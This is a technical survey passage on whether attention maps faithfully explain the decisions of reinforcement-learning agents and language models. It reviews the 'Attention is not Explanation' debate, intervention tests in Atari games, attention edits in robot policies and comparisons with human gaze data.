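Even when a heatmap puts every weight in the right place, whether the weights explain what the agent did is a separate question. Researchers who study language models debated this question in 2019, and later discussions have largely kept their tests and terms. Most of the debate applies to agents too, although agents raise some problems that text classifiers do not.

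### What the weights guarantee

The argument for treating attention weights as explanations is that the network uses them to compute its output, whereas a saliency map is only an estimate. This argument is strongest for an agent with a strict bottleneck, such as Mott and colleagues'. If a location's weight is zero, its value vector contributes nothing to that step's answer. Softmax weights never quite reach zero, but a small weight still limits the vector's contribution. At a weight of 0.001, a value vector of length 10 adds a vector of length 0.01.

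This guarantee applies to grid cells, which can contain information from neighbouring pixels, and it fails if a residual connection carries features around the attention module. It also applies only to the current frame. A dark region shows that the agent took almost nothing from there at that step, but the agent would not necessarily ignore an enemy that appeared there. The enemy would change the location's key, and the location might then receive most of the attention.

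### From a bright region to an action

An attention weight α doesn't measure the size of the vector v it multiplies. If one location has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so the location with the lower weight supplies about 85% of the total. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖αv‖, rather than α alone. This is easy to do in an agent because the network already computes both α and v.

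The mismatch is common in Transformers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes tokens that attract very high attention although they carry little information. In Vision Transformers, these sinks are typically background patches. One reason they occur is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to assign weight even when no token is useful to it. *VisiPruner* (2025) examined models that read both images and text, and found that image sinks had much smaller value vectors than other image tokens. In one example, removing the image sinks, which had a total attention weight of 0.053, moved 0.051 of that weight to similar sinks in the text.

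Vector length alone can also mislead, because vectors can cancel. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sinks in language models tend to point away from those of meaningful tokens, so sinks suppress weak contributions from elsewhere. If the other tokens add 0.3 in some direction and the sink adds −0.25, only 0.05 is left. A sink that seems to have no effect may therefore be changing the output.

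Attention weights can also sometimes be swapped without changing the action. Suppose an agent in Space Invaders attends to two identical aliens and its own ship, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 3, 3 and 1. The weighted sum is 2.8. If the two aliens swap weights, the sum and the action stay the same, but the brightest spot on the attention map moves to the other alien. The original map correctly shows which alien the network drew on more, but it would be wrong to say that the agent fired because of that alien and not the other.

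Mott and colleagues' agent avoids this simple case because its value vectors include each cell's position. But each head has 540 weights and produces an answer of only 184 numbers. Keeping the answer and the sum of the weights fixed imposes 185 conditions, which leaves at least 355 independent ways to change the weights slightly without changing the answer. The value vectors determine how different the resulting heatmaps could look.

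The later layers may also not use part of the attention module's output. Suppose that the displayed score has a weight of 0.8 and the value vector (0, 10), while the ball has a weight of 0.2 and the value vector (5, 0). The module outputs the weighted sum, (1, 8). If the policy uses only the first number, the score has no effect on the action, even though its weight is four times the ball's.

Finally, an agent may act because something is absent from the screen. Suppose an agent gives "stay" a fixed score of 1 and "dodge" a score of 3 times the amount of bullet in its answer. With no bullet on the screen, it stays. Its attention must still fall somewhere on the screen, but no bright region contains the reason, which is the bullet's absence. The maps from Itaya and colleagues' agent show a similar difficulty. At the start of a level in Ms. Pacman, the mask for the value estimate covered the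 whole screen. As the character ate the pellets, the mask shrank and the value estimate fell. The estimate was presumably low because so many pellets were gone, but the map can mark only the pellets that are left.

### "Attention is not Explanation"

The best-known criticism of attention maps is *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Most of its experiments used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. The model combines these vectors according to its attention weights, and a final layer makes a prediction from the result, much as in a bottleneck agent. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the predictions.

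They first compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no correlation. At 0.37, the measures agree on a little over two thirds of the pairs. Where a table cell has two figures, they are for the two classes the model had to tell apart.

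| Task | LSTM: gradients | LSTM: leaving words out | Simple encoder: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simple encoder processes each word separately, and its attention agrees with the gradients much better than the LSTM's does. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM's agreement is weaker because its vector at each word can contain information from all the others. They acknowledge that neither gradients nor leaving words out truly measures importance. But those two measures generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with the attention weights.

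They then kept the word vectors and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, attention emphasised the word "waste", and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that probability by 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found a set that emphasised "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. For many texts, the difference between the original and new weights was close to the maximum possible.

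The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are almost enough to identify the disease. The LSTM's attention weights therefore seem to matter more when the evidence is concentrated in a few places.

Some of the insensitivity elsewhere may come from counting a prediction as unchanged when it moves by no more than 0.01. A prediction that starts at 0.01 can fall to 0 and still count as unchanged, however far the model's raw score drops. Measuring the change in the raw score would show how much this matters.

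### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusions drawn from the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without using the layers that normally produce them, so a trained model might never produce such weights. Other weights that lead to the same prediction are also bound to exist when a model reduces a 179-word review to a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider attention one explanation of a prediction, and they argue that the existence of others does not refute it.

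They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with equal weights on every word and comparing F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup task and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. They dropped the last two tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Attention also agreed least with the other measures on the newsgroup task, so that disagreement is weak evidence about tasks that depend more on attention.

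Next they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that change alone. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on notes about patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less impressive.

A third test used the LSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help this model. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores.

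| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were better than those the simple model learned for itself on all four tasks. The last row comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter's own version of the search for alternatives. They trained a whole new model a to imitate the predictions ŷ of the original model b while moving its attention α away, using the loss

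L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures the difference in predictions, the second measures the difference in attention, and λ sets the balance between them. The method worked on film reviews, for example, where the new model had an F1 score of 0.906 and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Changing attention this much was harder than Jain and Wallace's method suggested. Except on anaemia, the adversarial weights were also poor guides for the simple model.

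The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their adversarial models are a reason for caution when looking for a single faithful explanation in the weights. But those models don't show that the original maps were wrong. Two Pong agents could behave identically while one watches the ball and the other watches the opponent's paddle, and both maps could be accurate. The guidance test shows that the LSTM's weights mark words that are useful for the task, but not that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words.

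Wiegreffe and Pinter add that the answer depends on whether one wants faithful explanations or only plausible ones. Some evidence counts against attention even as a plausible explanation. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied how attention maps affect people's trust in a model and reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention weights correlate well with other measures of importance, and still concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation.

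### Where the matter stands

Whether attention weights explain a decision is still contested, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which also notes that the original studies mostly tested classifiers. The usual position now is that researchers can use attention maps to form hypotheses but have to test them with interventions, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) similarly treats the weights in policies with attention as a natural first layer of attribution but not as reliable explanations on their own.

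Some recent work learns how far to trust each attention head. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, took 2,000 texts, removed random parts of each one 32 times, and measured how the probability of the language model's response changed. They then learned a coefficient θₕ for each head h, so that the influence of part i is

τᵢ = Σₕ θₕaₕ(i)

where aₕ(i) is the attention that head h pays to that part. On new texts, these scores were about as accurate as measuring many removals directly. A plain average over the heads was much worse for one of the models. This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about influence, but also that an uncalibrated map can miss it. Researchers could calibrate an agent's heads in the same way by removing parts of recorded frames, with separate coefficients for the policy and the value estimate.

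A related method shows why calibration may not be enough. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for language models that choose from a fixed list of answers. The probe used attention to predict how much removing each passage would change the model's confidence. The researchers then checked whether the highest-scoring passages matched evidence that people had marked. On 20 of 24 models, the probe found the marked evidence more often than actually removing passages did. It also did better when the model's answer was wrong.

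Cheng and colleagues aimed to find evidence relevant to the question, not the causes of the model's answer. Attention serves that aim if it finds the right passage even when the model answers wrongly, but the map then can't show what went wrong. Attention maps may also fail to explain why Sorokin and colleagues' agent played Breakout badly while seeming to follow the ball.

In some models, the attention weights pass a direct test. *CVTA* (2026) describes a network that predicts measurements such as those taken from hospital patients. Setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaling the rest raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while doing the same to the three least attended had almost no effect. The increase in error is useful evidence, but the lack of effect from the least attended variables is nearly guaranteed if their weights were already close to zero.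 Comparing the top three with three variables chosen by weight times value would be a harder test.

### What carries over to agents

Jain and Wallace's simple encoder treats each word separately, much as Leurent and Mercat's driving agent treats each vehicle. If the results carry over, attention should agree better with other measures of importance in the driving agent than in Mott and colleagues' agent, where each cell mixes information from several places and frames. One test would be to remove vehicles one at a time for the driving agent, blur cells one at a time for Mott and colleagues' agent, and calculate τ for each.

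The check with equal weights carries over less well. In Breakout, Itaya and colleagues' agent without masks scored slightly higher than the one with a policy mask, so the game doesn't require attention. Yet inverting the mask of the agent trained with one almost eliminated its score. An explanation is about the network that took the action, and that network can depend on its attention even if a different network could do without it.

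Agents also act many times in a row, which makes Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01 too lenient. If replacing the weights moves 0.01 of the action probability at every step, the chance of at least one different action over 100 steps is at least 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and after that the agent sees different frames. But many actions in a game hardly matter. A fair comparison would need both the action probabilities on recorded frames and the scores from complete games.

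Even with a bottleneck, a location that is dark in the current attention map may affect the agent's decision, because the agent may have read it ten steps ago and remembered it. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure when memory matters by shrinking the numbers in an agent's LSTM by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary, since the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. If memory does matter most then, a map of the current frame is least complete when the agent makes its most important move. Attention over memories can also give an incomplete explanation. In Bramlage and Cortese's maze, all the agent's heads highlighted the same memory, but the agent needed others too.

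A bright region may mark information that an actor-critic agent uses for its value estimate, which does not affect the agent's actions once training is over. In the example with the answer (1, 8), the value estimate might use only the second number. The bright region over the score would then correctly show what the value estimate depends on but be irrelevant to the move.

Greydanus and colleagues' saliency maps show that this happens in practice. In Breakout, the trained agent's value estimate depended on the upper left corner of the wall, where it was digging a tunnel, while its policy depended on the ball and the paddle. Someone who saw only the value map might conclude that the agent moved its paddle because of the tunnel. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted a new target while the value map still highlighted an alien the agent had just destroyed. The value map shifted to the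 new target only later, when a reward was close.

Separate masks for the policy and the value estimate can respond to the same object in opposite ways. In Seaquest, Itaya and colleagues' policy mask covered the oxygen gauge when oxygen was low and the submarine was rising, but not once the gauge was full. The value mask covered the whole gauge when it was full and shrank as the oxygen ran out. A single map for both outputs might have stayed bright over the gauge throughout, hiding the change that mattered to the action.

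DQN agents have no separate policy, but a similar problem arises. If a full oxygen gauge raises the estimated return of "up" from 4 to 7 and of "fire" from 5 to 8, it has a large effect on both estimates but doesn't change the choice. To find out what a bright region contributes to the action, one has to look at how it affects the difference between the estimates.

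## Tests that change the game and watch the agent

Games suit interventions because a researcher can move a wall or an enemy without changing anything else. Most published experiments of this kind use agents without an attention module, so researchers also have to decide which results apply to attention weights.

### A survey of 46 claims

Atrey and colleagues drew their 46 claims from a pool of 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of map.

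| Kind of map | Claims | Offering an explanation | With further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Hiding whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The three claims with further evidence show that a test can be simple. In Ms. Pacman, researchers suspected from their maps that the agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent didn't eat it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangle of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. Another team suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for air. They watched more games and found that it most often died by suffocating.

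Five of the nine attention claims come from Mott and colleagues, including the ones about trip-wires and the scanning of corridors. The other four come from Nikulin and colleagues, who, for example, saw attention concentrate at the end of a finished tunnel in Breakout and inferred that the agent considered shooting through it a good strategy. The list leaves out Mott and colleagues' pasted fish and their test of dim cells, which concern other claims. Because all nine claims come from only two papers, they are weak evidence about how researchers use attention maps in general.

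Some claims in the survey would be hard to test because it is unclear what the agent would do differently if they were false. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another, from Yang and colleagues' work on RS-Rainbow, is that the agent "celebrates in advance" when its gaze moves to the counter near the end of a race.

Atrey and colleagues' template for a falsifiable claim is meant to prevent this:

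{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel in Breakout, X is the bricks, R is a partly complete tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. Specifying R makes the claim testable, because an agent that represents tunnels should respond to a tunnel elsewhere on the wall, whereas one that has only learned to aim at the top left corner should not.

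### Changing pixels and changing the game

The state of the game determines the picture, which determines the network's output, which determines the action. Blurring a spot changes the picture without changing the state of the game, and often produces a picture the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues call this kind of change a distortion.

Instead, they changed the state of play using Toybox, a reimplementation of some Atari games that gives the researcher control over every object. They call a change semantics-preserving if it leaves the concept in question intact. For example, mirroring the wall in Breakout moves the tunnel but keeps it a tunnel. They call a change a fat-hand intervention if it also alters other things that matter. Moving the player's character, for example, changes its distance to every enemy at once.

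Whether an intervention preserves the concept depends on the claim being tested. For example, mirroring the wall preserves "a tunnel" but not "a tunnel on the left". Changing the game state can also produce a valid picture that the agent has never seen, so this method reduces the problem of unfamiliar input but does not eliminate it.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can verify an explanation without independent knowledge of how the system works. They rebuilt the Atari console as software that supplies gradients, so that a researcher can trace a pixel back to bytes of the console's memory. It reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly in 64 games. It would be useful for testing explanation methods because the right answers are available. But those answers cover only how the console works, so they can't show why a trained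 agent moved its paddle.

### Moved bricks, a false score and nearby enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims with A2C agents that had the standard convolutional network and no attention module. After training, they made three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring, and hiding whole objects.

In Breakout, the saliency maps highlighted a partly finished tunnel. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, which should have moved the highlight along with the tunnel. The highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so to test whether its position caused the difference, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The pattern still wasn't symmetric, which showed that saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

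This is good evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but the agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The researchers measured saliency and not the paddle's movement, so they tested the link from concept to representation but did not test the agent's behaviour.

The next claim comes from Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every corridor while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might use the score to track its progress along a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and followed 50 games per condition for 1,000 steps. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's saliency, compared with unaltered games.

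| Displayed score | Hiding objects | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Same number throughout | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The agent earned less reward when the score was false, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency changed over time in nearly the same way as in unaltered games. With gradient maps, the correlation between changes in saliency and reward was at most 0.286, which means that changes in saliency accounted for no more than about 8% of the variation in reward.

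Atrey and colleagues write that the correlations for hidden objects are insignificant in all but one condition, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Neither version is reliable, because the p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent, although successive steps in a game depend on each other. Part of the correlation may also be an artefact, because when an agent died, the researchers froze its reward and set the saliency to zero, which disrupted both at the same moment.

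The maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score harmed the agent's play. But they couldn't show how it used the score, because they were nearly the same whether the agent played well or badly.

The remaining claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the enemies' distance and saliency were only loosely related in maps made by hiding objects. In maps made by blurring, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. (The paper's text contradicts these figures by reporting no correlation.) When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the relation almost disappeared, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.13 for blurring and between −0.06 and 0.04 for hiding objects.

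So distance probably had little effect on saliency, and something that usually accompanies it in ordinary play may have produced the blurring result. The researchers moved only enemies that were already salient, so the test had less data for four of the enemies, and it could have missed a small effect. It also doesn't show that the agent ignores nearby enemies, because that would require recording whether the character turns away.

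### Which conclusions apply to attention weights

The correlations were measured for three saliency methods and one agent per game, so they can't be used to estimate the size of any effect in an attention map. The objection about unnatural images also doesn't apply to attention maps, because reading attention weights doesn't change the image.

The Breakout result is still a reason for caution with Mott and colleagues' agent. A head with a mostly "where" query would seem to have found any tunnel that formed in its area. Shifting the wall would test this, because the head's attention should move with the tunnel if it is based on content and stay where it was if it is based on position.

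The lesson of the false score probably applies even more strongly, because the same attention weight can pass on different content. Suppose the key encodes only that there are digits at the top of the screen, and the value vector encodes the number. The weight could be 0.4 whether the screen showed 100 or 900. If the network stored these scores as 1 and 9, it would receive 0.4 in one case and 3.6 in the other, so the agent might act differently even though the attention map was identical.

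*STAR* (2026) alters a robot policy's internal state while the policy runs. Attention maps from late layers stayed similar, and so did the share of attention on the object the robot was meant to handle.

Papers still tend to claim more about attention than their tests show. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) visualizes attention weights over the objects in a scene. The full agent's value network attended only to the target that gives the reward, while a version without the paper's "causal attention" attended to many objects. This comparison shows that causal attention changes which objects the network attends to. Moving the target, or editing its attention weight in the trained agent, would show whether the attended object had any effect on the agent.

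Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier interventions. They avoided this problem by testing agents without memory. Several of the best-known attention agents are recurrent, including the one by Mott and colleagues, so a test of these agents has to restore the network's memory before every trial.

### Simpler games that agents fail

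A drop in score after a change to the game is hard to interpret if the change also made the game harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* dealt with this by making games easier and testing the modified games on people. The researchers edited the console's memory during play because the games' source code isn't public. To stop the opponent in Pong while the ball moved away from it, for example, they read the ball's direction from memory and kept overwriting the opponent's position with its previous one.

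The HackAtari collection contains more than 224 variations of 33 games. About 130 people practised one of 15 original games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose in 13 games. The deep learning agents' scores fell in most of them, and even IMPALA, the most robust, lost more than half its performance in 10. The comparison slightly favours people, since they could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation and the agents could not. But some changes required hardly any learning, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, where the player has to cross a road.

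*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that importance maps of two ordinary Pong agents highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents' performance fell to the level of random play. The agents had evidently learned to rely on the opponent to locate the ball.

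The maps correctly showed that the opponent mattered. But a viewer who saw all three objects highlighted would probably assume that the agent was mainly following the ball and that the opponent mattered less. Hiding one object at a time corrects that impression.

### Saliency followed through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Beylier, Selder and colleagues, studies agents that have no attention module. It uses numbers that researchers can compare between agents instead of inspecting selected frames.

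The main method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, keeping the total the same. For each object o, the researchers then calculate

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

X is a fixed set of 50 labelled frames. The index k runs over the neurons in the last hidden layer that together account for 90% of the relevance, and Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k to the output. Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the total relevance that neuron k passes back to the object's pixels. Suppose two neurons have relevance 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball receives 0.7 of the first neuron's relevance and 0.2 of the second's. The ball's total is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

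Adding up attention over an object's pixels favours large objects. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) used an earlier version of the measure that averaged over the pixels instead. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's share of attention rose even in untrained networks. Comparing agents on the same frames is therefore safer than comparing objects within one agent. In actor-critic agents, the chosen layer also feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so the measure can't separate the two.

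#### Four algorithms in Atari

The first study trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and its variant QR-DQN) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. In Breakout, saliency in all the agents first shifted from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before the agents' results had noticeably improved. Later the agents diverged, and the bricks ended up with about 60% of total saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents but about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

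To find out whether this mattered, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (r_altered − r_original) / r_original

When the bricks were recoloured, the measure approached −1, an almost complete failure, for DQN and QR-DQN, and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any agent. This control rules out a general sensitivity to new colours, so the result is good evidence that the measure detects a real dependence on the bricks, though it doesn't show what the agents use them for.

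A follow-up varied the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn. The bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. Because only the buffer size changed, the link between saliency and robustness is more convincing than in a comparison of whole algorithms. However, the effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

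In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar profiles than agents trained with different algorithms. The R statistic, which is 0 when the groups overlap completely and 1 when they are fully separate, was between 0.80 and 0.93.

#### Two balls in Pong

The second study trained 50 agents on each of two versions of Pong that had a second ball but different rewards. In one version, the second ball brought no reward. In the other, hitting it earned a point and missing it lost one. The original ball was more salient when the second ball brought no reward, and the second ball was more salient when it affected the score (R = 0.97).

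Agents then faced 100 trials in which both balls reached the paddle's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. They mostly went for the more salient ball. Agents trained with the worthless ball still sometimes went for it, and it had also kept some saliency.

The test compares saliency with a choice the agent makes, which few saliency studies do. But reward could have shaped the saliency and the choice separately, so their agreement doesn't establish that one explains the other. A check that swapped the balls' colours is also weaker than it looks, because the software converts the frames to greyscale and a standard conversion gives the two colours similar brightness (236 and about 226 out of 255). Agents probably distinguished the balls by their movement, or by the opponent, which always follows the original ball.

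#### A simulated arm

The last study used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agent received images and proprioception, the body's information about its own joints and muscles. One task was to park a remote-controlled car with a joystick. Saliency grew first for proprioception, while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and then for vision, as reward came to depend on where the car was.

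In the other task, a screen showed which of four coloured buttons to press. Agents relied more on proprioception than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. The researchers trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, and the buttons became more salient (p = 0.009). However, these agents had hardly learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for the agents trained with fixed buttons, so the comparison is between successful agents and failing ones. Moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones would have tested more directly whether they relied on memory.

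#### Agreement between saliency methods

The researchers repeated the Atari and Pong analyses with plain gradients, with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad), and with blurring. All three methods reproduced DQN and QR-DQN's preference for the bricks, the differences between algorithms, and the preferred ball in each version of Pong. For the simulated arm, they tried only plain gradients. The buttons were again more salient when they moved, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

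The amount of saliency assigned to each part of the image differed between methods. In Pong, the three alternatives put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, far more than relevance propagation did. SmoothGrad also gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents. The conclusion that DQN agents depend more on the bricks than PPO agents do is therefore more reliable than a specific figure, such as DQN agents giving the bricks 60% of their attention.

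The same approach would work with an attention module. Researchers could add up the weights over each object's cells and track the totals through training, then test the result with a change like recolouring the bricks.

### Edited attention in robot policies

The most careful experiments on attention weights themselves used robot policies that learned from demonstrations, not from reward. *VLA-Trace* blocked the tokens that produce actions from attending to certain other tokens. When the image was blocked, the success rate of a policy called π₀.₅, averaged over four sets of tasks, fell from 96.9% to 1.0%. The same block reduced the success rate of another policy, OpenVLA, from 70.5% to 23.4%. As a control, blocking only the words of the instruction reduced π₀.₅'s success rate by just 1.3 points.

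OpenVLA's most attended patch was on the robot or a relevant object in 96% of steps, compared with 63% for π₀.₅, yet OpenVLA depended less on attention to the image at that stage. Its image information could also reach the action through the text tokens, which had attended to the image earlier. By another measure, the share of all attention on the robot and objects, π₀.₅ was slightly ahead (63% against 59%). So the overlap between attention and relevant objects is a poor guide to how much the action depends on that attention.

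Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, edited π₀.₅ more finely. The policy plans 50 movements at a time, with one token for each, and carries out the first five. The researchers kept the attention weights but replaced the direction of the value vectors for two tokens with directions from another scene. Doing this to the first and last tokens, which attract extra attention, lowered success by 3.6 points. Doing it to two ordinary tokens among the first five lowered it by 28.4. (The last token belongs to a movement that the robot never carries out, so the comparison isn't quite even.)

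In some layers, most of the attention went to a marker at the start of the text. Setting that marker's value vector to zero raised success by 13.2 points in one run and 6.0 in another. A policy can therefore perform better without a token it attends to heavily.

Zheng and colleagues also found that running the same unedited policy twice changed the outcome of 7 to 11% of episodes, because of tiny differences in how the hardware adds numbers. Without paired comparisons and an estimate of this noise, a researcher could mistake it for the effect of an edit.

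### A protocol for an agent with an attention module

No published study appears to have applied all the steps below to a reward-trained agent with an attention module. The trip-wires that Mott and colleagues described in Space Invaders, which are spots of attention on either side of the ship, would be a good first case.

The researcher should state the claim to be tested. In Atrey and colleagues' template, the claim might be that a bullet in the left-hand spot has a high attention weight, that the agent has learned to detect bullets crossing that spot, and that it moves right as a result. The main rival explanation is that the agent dodges any bullet that comes close. The researcher should fix the spot's outline before the test, since it is easy to redraw it around whatever turns out to matter.

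**Moving the object.** The experimenter saves the game and the network's memory just before the bullet arrives, and restores both for every trial. The experimenter puts the bullet inside the spot, then outside it but equally threatening, then removes it, recording the probability of moving right and the value estimate each time. The two explanations predict different results when the bullet is outside the spot.

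*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes two ways to edit attention. A routing intervention sets an attention weight to zero and rescales the rest, while a value intervention keeps the weights and replaces the value vectors they multiply. If the spot has half of a head's attention weight, setting that weight to zero doubles the contribution of every other location, which alone may change the agent's action. Replacing the spot's value vectors with those from the trial without a bullet avoids this rescaling.

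In this agent, the edit has to cover all four heads, since more than one may read the same cells. It should start when the bullet first appears, because by any later step the policy LSTM may have stored it. The researcher should also try including neighbouring cells in the edit, since the convolutional LSTM may have copied the bullet into them. The researcher should try the reverse edit too, inserting the bullet's value vectors into the trial without a bullet to see whether the ship moves.

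The edit to the spot needs a control, which is a similar edit to cells over something else, such as a shield, that have about the same total attention weight. The control edit replaces those cells' value vectors with ones from a frame without the shield, and it should change the module's output by about as much as the edit to the spot does. Swapping one empty patch for another would change nothing, so the spot would look important by default.

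Suppose the probability of moving right is 0.80 with the bullet in the spot and 0.20 without it. Editing the spot lowers the probability to 0.30, and editing the control region lowers it to 0.78. The spot accounts for 0.50 of the bullet's total effect of 0.60, and the control region for 0.02. The researcher would repeat this over many frames and several separately trained agents, then play complete games to see whether the difference affects the score.

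| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The ship dodges only bullets in the spot, and only the edit to the spot stops it | Strong support for the trip-wire |
| The ship dodges equally threatening bullets outside the spot | It responds to close bullets, and the spot is not a special boundary |
| The ship dodges bullets in the spot, but editing the spot changes nothing | The information arrives another way, such as through memory or neighbouring cells |
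| Both edits change the action equally | The policy is sensitive to any disturbance of this size, so the test is inconclusive |
| Only the value estimate changes | The spot matters to predicted reward but not to this move |
| The reverse edit makes the ship move when there is no bullet | What the agent reads at the spot is enough to trigger the move |

If the agent has a residual path, the researcher would also have to replace the bullet's features on that path. If the ship stops dodging only when both edits are made, either route alone is enough to make it dodge, and the attention map shows only one of them.

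## Comparing agents' attention with human gaze

Comparing an agent's attention maps with recordings of where people look takes less work than testing the agent by changing its game, which requires new work for every claim. The same recordings can be used for every agent that plays the game. Gaze is a reasonable guide to what matters on the screen, because people see fine detail only near the point they are looking at and have to move their eyes to what they need.

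Comparing an agent's attention map with human gaze can show whether the agent depends on what people look at, if the map is accurate. The comparison doesn't test that accuracy, so similarity to gaze is evidence that the map is plausible, not that it is faithful.

### The Atari-HEAD recordings

Most of these comparisons use the *Atari-HEAD* dataset (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019). It contains 117 hours of recordings of four amateurs playing 20 Atari games, with about 7.9 million actions and 328 million usable gaze samples. The eye tracker's average error was 0.4 degrees of visual angle, less than 1% of the screen's size.

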